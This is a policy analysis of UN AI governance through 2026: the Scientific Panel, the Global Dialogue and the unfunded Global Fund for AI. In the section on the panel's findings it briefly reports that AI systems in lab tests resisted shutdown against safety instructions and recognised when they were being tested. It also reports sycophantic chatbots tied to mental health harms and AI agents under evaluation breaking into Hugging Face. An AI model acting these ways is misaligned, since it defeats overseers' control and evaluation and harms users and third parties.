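Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in Bridgetown that a state that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the summit. Language is a good example. The Scientific Panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African ones and Caribbean creoles. A laboratory in California is unlikely to notice that its model gives dangerous medical advice in a creole it has hardly tested. People who speak the creole could find out if they had the training and enough computing power.

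Guterres said in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test AI and who is responsible for it, "safety travels with the technology", while a patchwork of incompatible rules protects nobody. This is another reason to include countries that build no frontier AI, since people there use the same models as everyone else.

On the other hand, summit time and leaders' patience are limited. CSIS thinks that having more than 1,000 participants at the Paris summit made consensus much harder to reach. A framework that 193 governments have to negotiate could easily be slower and vaguer than one agreed by the few that host the leading laboratories.

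But Paris is weak evidence that inclusion pushed safety aside. RUSI found that discussion of AI's current harms was also "notably muted" there, and the summit's largest sums were for investment in France and the EU, far larger than Current AI's $400 million. Safety and inclusion both seem to have lost out to national competition and the wish to attract money.

The choice of what to share creates a more serious conflict. A university in Nairobi can benefit from a powerful model that anyone can download, but a terrorist can download it too, and its developer cannot take it back. The Paris Statement favoured open models without discussing this problem. Training people to test AI is much less dangerous, as are the shared regional pools of chips that participants proposed in Bridgetown, provided somebody checks what users run on them. Guterres's calls in Paris for skills and infrastructure were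 therefore mostly compatible with safety. He did not ask for free access to every frontier model, which would have been harder to defend.

Mottley also wanted power over the sellers. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados would not need its own chips to set that condition, but it has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that objected could stop selling there. Companies would have more reason to accept the condition if big markets required it too. In a video message to the same summit, Macron similarly said that before entering a market, companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed.

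## What became of the things he asked for?

Guterres got both UN bodies he wanted, but by December 2026 there was no sign of the money he had sought for poorer countries. The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

### The rules for the Scientific Panel

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and draws up a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The list must balance regions and genders, exclude UN staff, and include no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. Candidates and serving members must disclose any financial, professional or personal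 interests that might affect their impartiality, but no rule disqualifies someone who has a conflict of interest.

The panel must produce an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI, and can add shorter briefs on single topics. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn governments about a danger but can't tell them which law to pass. The High-Level Advisory Body had wanted more frequent reports and meetings.

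Member states gave the panel no budget. The Secretary-General has to support it from existing UN resources. Governments, companies and foundations may also donate, but their donations have to be public. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, pointed out that the UN was cutting its workforce at the time, and that its digital technology office, which is central to supporting both new bodies, had only a handful of secure posts. They also worried that technology companies could use donations to gain political influence. Publishing the donations would make such influence easier to spot, but a panel that assesses AI could still come to depend on money from AI companies.

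Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations on resolution 79/325. Some commentators say the United States sponsored it, but the UN's account of the adoption mentions no American sponsorship. They are probably confusing it with resolution 78/265, the AI resolution of March 2024, which the US did lead. In August 2025 the US let the new resolution pass without a vote, though it could have demanded one. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against.

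### The vote on the panel's members

The US objected six months later, on 12 February 2026, when Guterres's list reached the Assembly, and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's report of the meeting. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies. The charge of overreach is weak, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly create subsidiary bodies and the panel can't regulate anything. Her complaint about priorities is more reasonable. The UN is short of money, and supporting the panel from existing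 resources takes staff time from other work.

Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The Group of 77 (2026) wanted impartial scientific advice so that its members could manage risks and become less dependent on foreign technology. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, urged the new members to protect the panel's independence, which it considered essential to the panel's legitimacy. Spain came closest to answering the Americans directly, saying that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

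Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly voted on all 40 names at once, so it could not oppose one without opposing the rest.

The 40 members come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States has two scientists on the body, although its government voted against it. China and Germany also have two members each, the maximum. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

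### What the panel found

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. It mainly warns that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that they will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the test results harder to trust.

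The panel also described harms and benefits that AI is already producing. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are circulating more often, and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear have been linked to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. Among the benefits, more than 3 million researchers use the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold predicted, and health workers in poor areas provide better care with AI tools adapted to local languages.

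Much of the report supports what Guterres said in Paris about the AI divide. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but use in the global South lags far behind. The panel argues that access is only part of the problem, because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. This is a better argument for capacity-building than the one Guterres gave, because it applies even where people can easily download free models.

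The panel appears to reuse Pilz and colleagues' estimates of the American and Chinese shares of computing power. It describes the machines they studied as the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, though these were only a partial sample.

The panel thinks policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. A yearly report can't do much about that, but the short briefs are more promising. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first one on 21 September. That brief dealt with a break-in that summer at the company Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI.

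The members say they did not try to cover every opportunity and risk in their first report, and that they expect to revise it as the field changes. The report represents a broad consensus, so no member has to agree with every point. It is not the official view of the UN or any government.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, because it leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into their policies. The worry is fair because officials often borrow definitions, but Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

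The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. The resolution left them little choice, but there is a good case for the rule. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. If the panel had told the United States what to regulate, it would have confirmed the American complaint within five months.

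### The overlap with Bengio's other report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February 2026, days before the Assembly appointed him to the panel. The two projects have a lot in common:

| | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The countries at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
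| Experts | Over 100 contributors, plus advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | 40 members from 37 countries |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |

The two reports overlap heavily on risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of policy experts who noticed that both reports discuss lost jobs, biological dangers and threats to personal autonomy, and that both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The panel also covers farming, education, culture and human rights. Its mandate comes from a body in which every country has a vote, which may reassure a health ministry whose government was not invited to Bletchley.

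For now, both the panel and the safety report continue. Because the same people have led both, their agreement on the dangers of advanced AI is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. It would make sense for the panel to rely on the report for the technical risks and spend its limited staff time on subjects the report omits.

### What happened at the Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues say that all 193 member states were there, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. The UN's figure is the safest, because the UN ran the meeting and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number.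 CADE's article also reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. Even 163 governments is far more than signed the declarations at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

Organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others chose safety. That helps explain why Guterres, who needed those governments' votes, put development ahead of safety in Paris.

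In Geneva, participants heard the panel's findings and discussed AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights. The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI is promising for development, but countries need capacity as well as access.
- Unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine who can build, govern and benefit from AI.
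- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and especially protect children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept this list, and it commits none of them to anything. At the meeting Tanner and colleagues describe, some experts found the Geneva discussion abstract, although several saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress, but the Geneva discussion produced neither.

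The United States took part despite its vote in February. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. In September the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The US is apparently willing to discuss AI at the UN as long as the discussions don't lead to rules.

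That makes it harder for the dialogue to make national rules compatible, as Guterres hoped it would. The two leading AI powers were also building their own groups that summer. By July 2026 the American-led Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Its task is harder than the first session's, because resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs to hold negotiations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution schedules that review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which starts in September 2027, though Tanner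 and colleagues place it at the same time as the New York session. On the resolution's schedule, governments will have some months after New York to turn any understandings into proposals. At the review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

### Where is the money?

Guterres kept his promise to report on voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building. The July 2025 report (UN, 2025) sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI skills, computing power or strategy (tier 0) to those that develop their own large models (tier 4). Because private investors have little reason to put money into the lowest two tiers, the report proposed a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has basic computing power in its universities or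 government institutions, a small number of AI specialists, and trials in fields such as health and farming. This goal is realistic, and much more modest than what Guterres called for in Paris.

The suggested sources of money are less realistic. One is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion at those rates would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions. The report compares this to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency. But Unitaid has been collecting that money since 2006, and the platforms' donations would be voluntary. Another proposal is to sell bonds to investors and repay them from donor governments' future contributions, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. This would provide money sooner, but only if governments first made binding pledges.

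In February 2026, Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, the top of the range. UN Geneva (2026) quotes him as calling this "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". That is true only of a company with revenue above $300 billion, but the sum is small by the industry's standards. In Geneva, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had reached nearly half a trillion dollars the year before. His target is about 0.6% of that amount.

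By early December 2026, there was no public record of any pledge toward the $3 billion sought for the Global Fund. Guterres told the Geneva meeting in July that he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations for the fund, but it is unclear whether he has. Xinhua reports that the Bridgetown summit in November ended with another appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

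Other organisations are trying to raise money separately. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" for Africa in February 2026, and according to UNDP (2026) they were still working in October to move it "from launch to delivery". The UN's financing report is cautious about such announcements because several earlier ones did not identify a source of money. It also warns that even if a proposed $60 billion African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing.

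The capacity-building network has made more progress. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated national centres to join it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). That is only just over a tenth of the UN's members, and nominating a centre is much easier than paying for one. Without the fund, the network could still be useful if well-equipped centres shared training and expertise with weaker ones, but it would do little for a country with no centre and no money to build one.

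Guterres's requests to companies have produced the least. In June 2026 he called on every major AI company to disclose its carbon, water and land footprint and to commit to powering all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030. Two weeks later he said a few had taken first steps. Governments and technology leaders have also not agreed on the global guardrails he asked for in Paris, so 21 months after that speech, in Bridgetown, he was still calling for a framework.
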